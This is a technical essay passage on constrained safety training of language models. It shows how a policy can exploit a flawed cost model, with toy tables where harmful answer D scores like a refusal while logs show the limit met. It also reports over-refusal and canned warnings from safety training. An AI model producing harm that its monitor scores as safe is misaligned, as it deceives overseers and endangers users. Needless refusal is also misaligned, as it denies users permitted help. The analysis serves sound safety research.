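Outside checks of the Beaver models help only partly. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, used the models to judge a method for steering language models as they generate text, and report high agreement with human annotations of 100 responses. They used the cost model to decide which of two responses was less harmful. Adding the same error to every score wouldn't change those decisions, so doing well at this task can't show whether the cost model's zero is in the right place.

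*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, also tested the first Beaver cost model. The model scored 61.7% on comparisons of ordinary chat responses, where guessing would score 50%. These comparisons test general answer quality, which a cost model isn't trained to judge. To find the hidden limit of a constrained policy, an evaluator would have to compare cost scores with new human labels on that policy's own responses.

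## What happens to the price when the policy exploits the cost model

Training can amplify the cost model's errors. It makes responses with good penalized scores more likely, and some of these score well only because the cost model underestimates their harm. As training continues, such responses can make up a growing share of the policy's output. This is a form of overoptimization, in which the learned score improves or stays within its limit while the quality it stands for gets worse.

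### The payment for underestimated harm

As before, the penalized score consists of the score that an accurate cost model would give, R − λH, and a term for the cost model's error, C − H:

R − λC = R − λH − λ(C − H)

The last term rewards responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. If the model underestimates harm by one point, C − H is −1 and the response gains λ. A response with one point less true harm gains the same amount, so training does not favor the real reduction over the error. Raising λ, the standard reaction to a harmful policy, increases both gains.

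The KL coefficient β determines how strongly the policy reacts to the cost model's errors. In the optimal-policy formula, underestimating a response's harm by u points multiplies that response's weight by exp(λu/β). With λ at 0.775 and an underestimate of four points, the factor is 22 when β is 1 and about 240,000 when β is 0.25.

### A harmful answer that scores like a refusal

In the two-response example, A is helpful but harmful (R = 2, true cost +2), B is a refusal (R = 0, true cost −2), and the threshold is −1. Here we add a third response, D, in place of the harmless forensic answer from the earlier example. D is as helpful and as harmful as A, but it is worded so that the cost model scores it at −2, like a refusal. The starting model gives A 49% of the time, B 50% and D 1%.

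The limit now constrains only A. B and D both have a learned cost of −2, so the average learned cost depends only on the share of A. A threshold of −1 permits A 25% of the time, whatever β is. B and D make up the other 75%. They differ only in reward, so the ratio of D to B is 0.02·exp(2/β), which grows very quickly as β shrinks.

| β | λ without D | λ with D | Share of D | Truly harmful responses | True average cost |
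|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.049 | 1.013 | 3.9% | 28.9% | −0.85 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 9.7% | 34.7% | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.637 | 0.543 | 39.1% | 64.1% | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.569 | 0.311 | 73.8% | 98.8% | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.527 | 0.125 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 2.00 |

Without D, 25% of the responses are harmful in every row. Adding D leaves the average learned cost at −1 in every row, so the training log still shows the policy meeting the limit exactly. But D replaces the refusals, and at β = 0.25 almost no harmless responses remain.

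The multiplier falls because D earns two points of reward and the cost model assigns it the same cost as a refusal, so being allowed to give A more often is worth less. As β approaches zero, λ, the price of harm, approaches zero instead of the 0.5 it would approach without D, and in that limit every response is harmful.

Even if the starting model gave D once in 10,000 responses instead of once in 100, 53% of the responses at β = 0.25 would be harmful.

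Tightening the limit barely reduces harm. At β = 0.25, lowering the limit from −1 to −1.9 cuts the share of A from 25% to 2.5% and raises λ from 0.311 to 0.471. The share of harmful responses drops only from 98.8% to 98.4%, because D replaces nearly all of the lost A. Someone reading the log would see a stricter limit and a higher price of harm, and could wrongly conclude that harm had fallen substantially.

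### Why a falling multiplier is ambiguous

Suppose instead that D is a good answer, as helpful as A but with a true cost of −2. The cost model is now right about it. D has the same reward, learned cost and starting probability as before, so the policy, the multiplier and the whole training log are also the same, with λ falling from 0.569 to 0.311 at β = 0.25. But only 25% of the responses are now harmful.

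A falling multiplier can therefore mean that the policy has learned to be helpful without causing harm, or that it has learned to give harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless. These two cases look the same in the log because both λ and the average cost come from the cost model. Multiplying λ by the cost gap of a named pair doesn't distinguish them either. For A and B, the product falls from 2.27 to 1.24 in both cases, and for D and B it is zero.

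Dai and colleagues plot the multiplier and the moving average of the cost during the first round of Safe RLHF. They explain that a smaller multiplier avoids over-optimizing for harmlessness once the model meets the limit. This interpretation is right if the cost model was accurate on the responses the policy was giving by then, but the two curves don't show whether it was.

### Refusals that score too well

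Cost models can also underestimate the cost of refusals, for example if annotators nearly always judged the reply with a stock warning to be less harmful. Suppose D is replaced with W, a refusal that adds such a warning. Its true cost is −2, the same as B's, but the cost model scores it at −6. Its reward is 0, and the starting model produces it 1% of the time.

The effect depends on whether λ is fixed. With β at 1 and λ fixed at 0.775, the policy gives W 25% of the time, and refusals of both kinds rise from 75% to 82%. If training instead adjusts λ to keep the average cost at −1, λ falls to 0.589 and the harmful answer A rises from 25% to 36%. Each W lowers the average cost so much that the policy can give A more often and still meet the target. At β = 0.25, it gives A 60% of the time and W 35%, with few plain refusals.

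The same error therefore produces too many refusals under a fixed weight and too much harm under a limit on the average cost. In a real model, the two problems could appear on different prompts, with stock warnings on mildly sensitive questions lowering the average enough to allow harmful answers elsewhere.

The best-known reports of overoptimized harmlessness come from training without a separate limit on harm. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early Anthropic models that gave the same exaggerated replies to all remotely sensitive questions. The models recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A single preference model, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, supplied the reward.

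Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. On prompts designed to provoke harm, the policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the comparison data, where the preference model had seen few examples. On ordinary prompts, its scores were still in the normal range. The researchers also blame how they collected the data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies at each step, so the model easily learned to reply "I can't answer that" but learned little about what an excellent harmless reply looks like.

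A follow-up from Anthropic, *Constitutional AI* (2022), replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a language model's. Too much training still made the policy overly harsh, or led it to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. Overconfident labels may have been part of the cause. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, its stated probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% made the policy's responses less extreme, as one would expect if labels near 0 or 1 push the learned scores too far apart.

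The same paper reports a rare human measurement of harmlessness during training. Crowdworkers compared successive versions of a model trained on the older human preferences. They had new instructions to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model's harmlessness rating fell late in training, and the researchers suspect that the model had become more evasive. Yet a separate score for absolute harmfulness, learned from human ratings and averaged over 64 hand-picked prompts, kept improving. Whether this counts as overoptimization depends on whether the standard for true harm includes evasiveness.

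Later experiments in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) show what happens when a policy is rewarded only for safety. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, received a reward of 1 if a safety classifier approved both its reasoning and its answer, and 0 otherwise. A second reward used a helpfulness score, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe responses. The figures below are for answers without a reasoning trace.

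| Training | Refusals | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to a larger Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| Safety classifier only | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Classifier and helpfulness | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% |

Most of these refusals were appropriate, since the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. But if the 96.6% covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. The classifier was right to treat these refusals as safe, and both outside judges agreed. The problem was that the reward ignored helpfulness. Constrained RLHF includes a reward model to discourage such refusals, but a very large λ would outweigh it.

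The last row is harder to interpret because the two judges' harm rates for the model that rarely refuses differ by almost 12 points. Both show a large improvement over the untrained model, but the remaining harm rate could be 2% or 13%.

Kim and Kumar (2026) write in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that over-refusal is still a common result of safety training. To keep the policy from learning to refuse everything, they mix harmless prompts into training and score the answers for helpfulness. Their experiments also show that a model's safety score may reflect little of the rest of its behavior. They compared three ways of rewarding a model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then answering safely. All three produced about equally safe answers to harmful prompts, but two of them made the model less helpful on harmless ones.

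### Experiments with a known true score

To measure overoptimization directly, researchers need a true score to compare with the learned one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) gets this score from a reward model used in place of people. This "gold" model labels the training comparisons, a separate "proxy" model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the proxy. Both models can then score every version of the policy. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the main result is that the gap between proxy and gold scores grows along predictable curves as optimization gets stronger. Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimization.

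Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used a constraint to keep the proxy score from exceeding the level beyond which true quality may start to fall. They call this level a proxy point and find it by experiment. The multiplier in their method limits a reward that has become unreliable, whereas in Safe RLHF it limits a cost.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach against several others. Its experiments started from Alpaca-7B, as Safe RLHF did, and used a gold model with 8 billion parameters and proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion. The constraint kept the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. The same thing happens in the table for response D, where the learned cost is −1 in every row and the true cost ranges from −0.85 to 2.

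Their experiments also help explain why policies find errors so readily. They trained a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the reward model's training data, and used it to check whether a new response contained any token that this data would not support. For responses without such tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model in 75.91% of comparisons with the starting model's answers. For responses with them, agreement was 58.10%, not far above chance. As training went on, a growing share of the policy's responses contained such tokens. A cost model's accuracy on its original test data may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the responses that determine λ at the end of training.

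Better accuracy on fixed data may not help much either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring. These models beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained on their scores.

The most common remedy, which Safe RLHF uses, is to retrain the scoring model on the policy's latest responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies and policies. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting model passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at similar divergences. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

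Retraining worked best when Wolf and colleagues kept all the earlier comparisons and restarted the policy from the original model each round. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, one that had been badly overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

All of these experiments measured general answer quality, and a gold model is more consistent than human annotators. A cost limit also creates a different pressure, because a policy always gains from a higher reward but gains nothing from a lower cost once λ reaches zero. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the question of harm by placing language models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, but hidden safety did not improve and sometimes got worse. Some models had high rewards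 and poor safety even before training on the task.

Gold-model experiments on cost models for language are hard to find. Li and colleagues studied simulated robots whose true costs were known, and some of their policies met the limit on learned cost while exceeding the limit on true cost. But the final costs aren't enough to tell how much of the excess came from errors present from the start and how much from training that steered the policy toward them.

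### Human labels in Safe RLHF

The strongest evidence against serious exploitation is that human-labeled harm fell from 53.08% to 2.45% of responses over Safe RLHF's three rounds. If answers like D had become dominant, as they do in the example at low β, crowdworkers should have found far more harm, unless they overlooked it too. Their direct comparisons are further evidence, since they put the final model's harmlessness rating 238 Elo points above Alpaca-7B's, equivalent to winning about 80% of comparisons.

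Retraining the cost model between rounds should have limited exploitation. Fresh labels on the current policy's responses, including its answers to deliberate attacks, could correct an error before the next policy exploited it further. But Dai and colleagues measured each round's KL penalty from the previous round's model, which suggests that they also continued training from that model, the riskier choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The human labels suggest that this choice did no great damage here.

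These labels are weaker evidence about harms that crowdworkers can't recognize. The cost models had learned from judgments made under the same guidelines, so both the cost model and the crowdworkers could miss a dangerous technical detail. The evaluation prompts included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, but those attacks targeted earlier versions of the model. The result also doesn't show what would have happened in a single long round with one cost model, or whether any particular fall in λ reflected real progress.

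Safe RLHF looked much worse in a later test. Pandit and colleagues gave 120 unseen jailbreak prompts to a Safe RLHF policy and to their own model, CS-RLHF, and scored the responses with CS-RLHF's cost model. It rated 98 of the Safe RLHF responses unsafe, compared with 14 of CS-RLHF's.

The comparison favors CS-RLHF, because its policy was trained on the same score used to judge the responses. If that policy had learned to exploit its cost model, its figure of 14 would be too low. Human judges saw a smaller difference. Across 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, they found CS-RLHF's response more harmless on 677 and Safe RLHF's on 455.

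For the Safe RLHF policy, the judge was at least independent, and 98 out of 120 is far from 2.45%. The two figures are compatible, since jailbreak prompts are harder and Pandit and colleagues' standard of safety is stricter. But the test shows that a low rate of harm on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

It is less clear that the 98 responses exploited the cost model. They did so only if Safe RLHF's own cost model gave them low scores. If it gave them high scores, the cost model was right and the policy had failed to apply its training to unfamiliar attacks. Pandit and colleagues don't report those scores. On 1,000 other prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model classified 906 of this policy's responses as unsafe, so it may well have flagged most of the 98 too.

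One published example resembles D. Asked how to launder money through a business, the Safe RLHF policy called it highly illegal, advised against it, and then described moving the money through a series of accounts. A cost model that gave too much credit for the warning would underestimate the harm of this answer, but a single example can't show that the Safe RLHF cost model did so.

The expert reviews in the same paper allow a rough check for exploitation on ordinary prompts. A policy that exploits its cost model should produce more harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe. Among responses scored as safe, experts should then reject a larger share from that policy than from one trained on a different cost model.

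| Cost model | Policy | Approved responses | Judged unsafe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |

The CS-RLHF cost model made fewer such mistakes on its own policy than on the other policy, so it shows no sign of exploitation. The Safe RLHF cost model made more on its own policy, as we would expect from exploitation, but the difference is based on 8 and 13 responses and could easily be chance. Both cost models did worse on the Safe RLHF policy, which suggests that its responses contained more harm to begin with.

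## Ways to make the harm price readable and reliable

Giving the cost score a meaningful unit and correcting its errors are separate tasks. The harm price can be readable even when the cost model misses serious harms, and an operator may be unable to interpret the units of a cost model that resists exploitation. Some well-known methods do neither and only make λ easier to find.

### Costs as probabilities

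The simplest way to give the cost score a unit is to make it a probability. Pandit and colleagues use a classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe. If the estimates are accurate, the average cost is the expected share of unsafe responses. A threshold of 0.05 then allows 5% of responses to be unsafe, and λ/100 is the reward gained by raising that limit by one percentage point. Averaging probabilities also avoids the distortion that averaging log-odds introduces into the limit, because the result is itself a rate.

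In the two-response example, suppose the helpful but harmful answer A has a 95% chance of being labeled unsafe and the refusal B has a 5% chance. A limit of 27.5% unsafe responses then allows A a quarter of the time, as before. With β = 1, λ is 3.44, so each extra percentage point of unsafe responses is worth about 0.034 reward points.

This interpretation requires calibration. Among responses with a cost of 0.35, annotators should label about 35% unsafe. A classifier can put nearly every response on the correct side of 0.5 and still fail this test. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, the response flatly refuses a request for sensitive information from government databases. Their classifier gave the refusal a cost of 0.35, which counts as safe. But a policy that gave only such refusals would appear to produce 35% unsafe responses.

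Probabilities also leave out severity. Suppose a catastrophic answer and a mildly offensive one both have a 95% chance of an unsafe label, but the catastrophic one earns half a point more reward. With β at 1, training favors the catastrophic answer by a factor of 1.65. A developer could account for severity by estimating the probability of each level of harm, then adding the probabilities up with weights that make its value judgment explicit, such as 1 for minor harm and 100 for severe harm. λ would then be the price of one minor harm.

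### Dividing scores by their spread

A developer can also keep an unbounded cost score and measure it in standard deviations. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Aware Budget-Tier Routing for Runtime Agent Memory*, use this technique to balance an AI agent's task performance against its computing costs. They multiply the cost term by the ratio of the task reward's standard deviation to the cost term's standard deviation, so a weight of 1 gives the two terms the same spread.

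For harm, the penalized score would be R − w·(s_R/s_C)·C, where s_R and s_C are the standard deviations of reward and cost and w is the chosen weight. Doubling every cost also doubles s_C, so the score doesn't change. Han's training divided the combined score by its spread, which cancelled the multiplier. This formula rescales only the cost term, so w keeps its effect.

The drawback is that the spread depends on the policy. Suppose harmful responses score four units above harmless ones, and the standard deviation of the reward stays at 1. When half the responses are harmful, s_C is 2, so a weight of 1 gives a λ of 0.5. When 5% are harmful, s_C is 0.87 and the same weight gives a λ of 1.15, which rises to 2.51 when 1% are harmful. The penalty on each harmful response therefore grows as such responses become rarer, and shrinks again if they become common.

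Measuring both spreads once, on a fixed set of responses, would stop this drift. The weight w would then have a constant meaning, but that meaning would depend on the set chosen. A set with few harmful responses would have a small cost spread, so the same w would penalize harm more heavily.

Squeezing scores into a fixed range also distorts them, by shrinking the gaps between extreme scores. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) train models to draw floor plans, using an unbounded preference score alongside rule-based rewards. To combine the two, they pass the preference score through tanh(score/α), which keeps it between −1 and 1. They note that this changes the preference scale that the policy sees and can upset its calibration. With α at 2, raising the original score from 0 to 1 adds 0.46 to the squeezed score, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.02. Applied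 to costs, the function would hide most of the difference between a bad answer and a catastrophic one.

### Ratings as anchors

Pairwise comparisons don't fix the zero of a score, and they tie its unit to annotator noise. Absolute ratings can supply both a zero and a unit. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested combining the two methods on 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and made 45,900 pairwise judgments. The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they rated them (0.697).

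Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons to order the paintings and ratings to set the scale. They chose as anchors paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. Then they converted each comparison-based score q into a rating with the formula 1 + 4σ(aq + b), choosing a and b to fit the anchors. The constant a sets the unit and b sets the zero, neither of which the comparisons determine.

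With anchors, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them. This is good evidence that anchors stabilize a scale, but weaker evidence that the scale is right, because the anchors pulled both methods towards the same ratings.

Experts could rate the harm of a few hundred reference responses, and developers could fit every new cost model to those ratings. A threshold of −3 would then mean the same thing in every training round. But if the reference responses are ones on which raters agree, they are likely to be easy cases, such as open threats, and a scale fitted to them may be wrong for harms that take expertise to recognize. Ratings, like severity levels, can be added up only if equal differences between them represent equal differences in harm.

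### Quoting prices for named responses

Developers can get a readable price without collecting new data by multiplying λ by the difference in cost between two published responses. The result doesn't depend on the cost score's unit or zero point. Equivalently, they can rescale the costs so that a specified refusal scores 0 and a specified harmful answer scores 1, which makes λ the price of giving that answer instead of that refusal.

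A list of such prices also makes some errors visible. In the earlier case, annotators' judgments put two rude replies 2.94 units apart and a bad and a catastrophic answer about a pathogen only 0.85 units apart. With λ at 0.775, the price of the slightly ruder reply is 2.28 reward points and the price of the catastrophic detail is 0.66. A safety specialist would see at once from these prices that something was wrong, but couldn't tell from λ alone. The list can't correct the error, though, and it can't expose errors on responses left out of it.

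### Asking how much people care

None of these remedies measures how much helpfulness people would give up to avoid harm. To measure that, annotators have to express how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always find the most preferred model from choices between responses alone. For example, two developers may choose the same response to every prompt but want different models because they disagree about which prompts matter most.

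Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 amounts, and the labelers reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. The scoring model learns by ordinary regression to make the difference between two responses' scores as close as possible to the stated amount.

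The clearest test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts selected a preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In a full training run, the two methods favored the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the stated amount, training on amounts led 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style, which suggests that it gave up small improvements for larger ones.

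Scores trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than scores trained on choices, but this result is harder to interpret. Choice-trained scores have a different unit from the amounts, so unless the researchers rescaled them first, some of the improvement comes from matching units and isn't evidence of which scores better reflect importance.

The amounts concern overall quality and the payments were hypothetical, so they can't be used directly as a price of harm. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, so the final unit is no longer the dollar.

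Designers of a constrained method could ask people separately what they would pay for more help and what they would pay to avoid harm. Dividing both amounts by the same number would preserve the exchange rate between help and harm, but dividing them by different numbers would change it. Suppose a labeler would pay $4 for a better explanation and $20 to remove a dangerous instruction. Dividing both by 10 keeps the safety fix worth five times as much as the explanation. Dividing the first by 2 and the second by 20 makes the explanation look twice as valuable as the safety fix.

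If help and harm were measured in the same currency, 1 would be a natural reference point for λ, because training at that value maximizes stated benefit minus stated harm. A λ of 3 would mean the limit is stricter than the labelers' valuations imply. The stricter limit might still be the right policy, because the people harmed by an answer are often neither the user nor the labeler, and because willingness to pay depends on income.

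An analyst can also estimate the exchange rate from choices that force people to trade help against harm, as travelers trade time against money. The analyst could collect overall preferences between responses and fit the log odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ to a·ΔR − b·ΔC, where ΔR and ΔC are the differences in reward and cost. Annotator noise again cancels in the ratio b/a. If a were 0.4 and b were 0.6, people would give up 1.5 reward points to avoid one unit of cost. The analysis would need many judgments because Safe RLHF's annotators agreed least often on overall preferences. The ratio would also leave out any harm that both the annotators and the cost model missed.

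### Finding λ for a given cost model

Some methods take the cost model as it is and focus on finding the right multiplier, λ. Huang and colleagues' method, Constrained Alignment via dualization (CAN), computes λ from stored scores before training the language model. In one illustration, they used 128 responses from a starting model to each of 1,000 prompts. Developers can reuse the same scores to find λ for a different threshold or β.

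CAN avoids the oscillation that alternating updates cause and the lasting effects of a poor starting value. The resulting λ estimates the shadow price better, but it has the same arbitrary unit and reflects the same errors in the cost model.

It may also miss an exploit that the starting model rarely produces. Suppose answer D is as harmful as A but has the learned cost of a refusal, and the starting model gives it once in 10,000 responses. A sample of 128 responses has only a 1.3% chance of containing it. At β = 0.25, a calculation that leaves out D gives a λ of 0.569 and predicts 25% harmful responses. Training with that λ would produce 48%, while the average learned cost would be −1.31, still within the limit of −1.

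Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), from Chittepu and colleagues, does a similar search for λ while keeping the language model's weights frozen, then uses R − λC to choose among the model's responses. Their guarantee covers the error from calibrating λ on a limited number of prompts and responses, but takes the reward and cost models as given. λ keeps its meaning as a shadow price when the system chooses among complete responses, though they describe it as a heuristic when the system steers the text token by token.

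The cost unit can interfere with LARA's search for λ between zero and a fixed ceiling. Dividing all the costs and the threshold by ten multiplies the correct λ by ten. If the correct λ is then above the ceiling, the search returns the ceiling instead.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues avoid the search altogether. They choose a weight λ in advance and maximize

E[R] − λ·max(E[C] − t, 0)

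The penalty applies only above the limit. In the original two-response example, where the harm price is 0.775, any weight above 0.775 keeps the optimal policy within the limit. Weights of 1, 3 and 30 all lead to the same policy, with A at 25%. A fixed weight large enough to enforce the limit is therefore an upper bound on the harm price and can be far above it.

Pandit and colleagues' theorem gives a penalty weight that is supposed to be large enough even when the price is unknown. If no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, a weight of at least R_max/ε should keep the average cost within ε of the limit. With this weight, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε has a penalty larger than R_max, so its total score is below zero. A policy that meets the limit has no penalty, and Pandit and colleagues assume its total is at least zero, which would make it the better choice.

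That last step fails if the best policy within the limit has a negative average reward. This can easily happen because rewards trained on comparisons have no natural zero. Suppose R_max is 10 and ε is 0.1, so the theorem requires a weight of 100. One response has a reward of 10 but exceeds the limit by 0.15, so its total is 10 − 100 × 0.15 = −5. The only alternative exactly meets the limit and has a reward of −10, so its total is also −10. The first response has the higher total, so the policy will produce it even though it exceeds the limit by more than ε. A weight of 2R_max/ε would fix the proof.

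The published guarantee therefore depends on where the reward's zero is set as well as on the scales of both scores. It is also weak at practical weights. If rewards range from −10 to 10, a weight of 30 guarantees only that the average cost is at most 0.67 above the limit. If costs are probabilities and the limit is 0.5, no policy can exceed the limit by more than 0.5 anyway. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they use a moderate weight in practice and don't base it on R_max.

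In their experiment, a weight of 30 made many answers less helpful, although in theory raising a weight that is already large enough has no effect. One likely reason is that training estimates the average cost from small batches. Even when the policy's true average is within the limit, some batches exceed it by chance and trigger the full penalty, so a larger weight pushes the policy further below the limit.

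The experiment in which Pandit and colleagues replaced Safe RLHF's cost model also varied the type of penalty. The figures are the shares of responses that human evaluators judged safe:

| Cost model | Adaptive multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Pandit and colleagues | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The fixed penalty helped with both cost models, and much more with the new one. But the same weight is a different penalty on each cost scale, so these results can't separate the benefit of a fixed penalty from the effect of its size.

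### Pessimistic scores and ensembles

To make a cost model harder to exploit, developers can train it to give high harm estimates where it has little evidence. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, did the equivalent for rewards. They repeatedly sampled several responses, picked the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained the model to lower that response's score relative to a reference policy's responses while still fitting the human comparisons. Sampled summaries selected using the adjusted model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model.

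Pessimism about costs means raising the scores of responses that the policy favors. This could remove D's advantage if the training data contained nothing like D, because the cost model could raise D's score without fitting any comparison worse. If annotators had compared D with refusals and found them equally harmless, those comparisons would keep D's score low. Pessimism therefore addresses errors caused by missing data but can't correct a mistake that the annotators shared.

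It can also raise the costs of harmless answers that the data don't cover, such as the earlier explanation of how laboratories detect poison. The policy would then refuse more often. λ would also change, and any increase would partly reflect the developer's caution rather than a higher value placed on avoiding harm.

The developer can also get a pessimistic estimate by training an ensemble of cost models and using their highest score, or their average plus a multiple of their disagreement. If three models score D at −2, −1 and +1, D counts as harmful under the highest score. But the models need a common unit first. Otherwise, two models that make identical predictions on different scales might score an answer at +4 and +8, and the developer would mistake the gap for uncertainty. Models trained on the same labels also tend to make the same mistakes.

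### Fresh labels and an independent judge

New human labels on the current policy's responses are the most direct check on cost-model errors. They can correct the cost model between rounds, as in Safe RLHF, or adjust it during training, as PbCRL does when it matches violation rates. They also provide an estimate of the harm rate that doesn't depend on the cost score. With 400 labels and a true rate of 10%, the estimate will usually fall within three percentage points of the truth. Rare harms require far more labels, because if one response in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none.

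A developer could also use these labels to set the multiplier λ. In ordinary constrained training, the learned cost both shapes the policy and determines whether λ should rise. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes the proxy-Lagrangian method, which separates these two uses. Designed for non-differentiable constraints, the method trains the model on a smooth substitute and updates the multiplier using the original constraint. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) extends this separation to the data, using a training set for the model and a validation set for the multiplier.

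In RLHF, the policy would still train on R − λC, but the update for λ would use human labels or a separate judge:

λ ← λ + η·(average harm according to the judge − limit)

Only one number, λ, passes from the judge to the policy, which gives the policy little opportunity to exploit the judge's own errors.

In the example with D, suppose the starting model gives D 1% of the time and β is 1. When the learned cost controls λ, λ settles at 0.735 and 34.7% of the responses are harmful. If an accurate judge controls λ instead, it rises to 0.916, and the harmful share falls to the intended 25% as the policy gives A less often to make up for D. But 0.916 is still a price per unit of learned cost. With an accurate cost model, the same limit on true harm would have a price of 0.775.

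With β at 0.25, using the judge to set λ can't fix the policy, because D and the refusal have the same learned cost and no value of λ favors one over the other. λ would keep rising and A would disappear, but more than 98% of the responses would still be harmful. The developer would at least see λ rising while the judge continued to report violations. When the learned cost sets λ instead, the same failure produces a low λ and an average cost exactly on target.

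These calculations assume that training reaches a stable solution. When the policy and the multiplier respond to different measurements, the usual theory for constrained problems doesn't apply. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* notes that one can't expect to find an equilibrium efficiently. Both 2018 papers study either ordinary classifiers or constrained optimization in general, so they don't show how well the method would work for language models.

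### What a confidence bound covers

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), which Chittepu and colleagues introduced in 2025, accounts for the possibility that the average cost on a limited set of test prompts may be lower than the true average by chance. The test for releasing a model, described earlier, therefore uses an upper bound, the test average plus t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the cost, m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the chosen confidence level.

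The proof assumes that each learned cost is an unbiased measurement of the quantity to control, which is true by definition because that quantity is the average learned cost. The guarantee therefore covers sampling error but not any difference between learned cost and true harm.

With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and 90% confidence, the bound adds about 0.2 to the test average, so a model with a test average of −0.25 would pass a limit of zero. But if the cost model underestimated harm by 0.5 on average, the tested model's true average cost would be about +0.25. Testing more prompts would shrink the 0.2 margin but not the 0.5 error. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts, and they warn that new kinds of attack could weaken the guarantee.

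During training, HC-RLHF adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average cost. This tightens the limit to improve the chance that the model passes the final test. The Lagrange multiplier λ then reflects the tighter limit, so it will generally differ from the λ of an ordinary run with the same threshold.

The same kind of test could use human labels instead of learned costs. If annotators find no unsafe responses in a random sample of 299, a developer can be 95% confident that annotators would label fewer than 1% of all responses unsafe. This bound describes harm as annotators judge it and has no arbitrary unit.

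### Limits on the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* proposes Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the policy's costs with those of a reference model. RAD starts from first-order stochastic dominance. When each model's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the policy passes if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at every position, or quantile, including among the worst responses.

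True dominance depends only on the order of the cost scores. Doubling every score, or applying any other increasing function to all of them, can't change which model is lower at each quantile. A dominance limit would therefore not need a fixed unit or zero point for the scores.

This advantage may not hold for comparison-trained costs, which may have a different free offset for each prompt. Suppose the reference model's cost is 0 on each of two prompts. A new policy lowers the cost to −3 on the first prompt and raises it to +1 on the second. Its worst cost is higher than the reference model's, so it doesn't pass. Adding 2 to all scores for the first prompt changes no predicted comparison within a prompt, but the reference costs become 2 and 0 and the new costs become −1 and +1, so the new policy passes.

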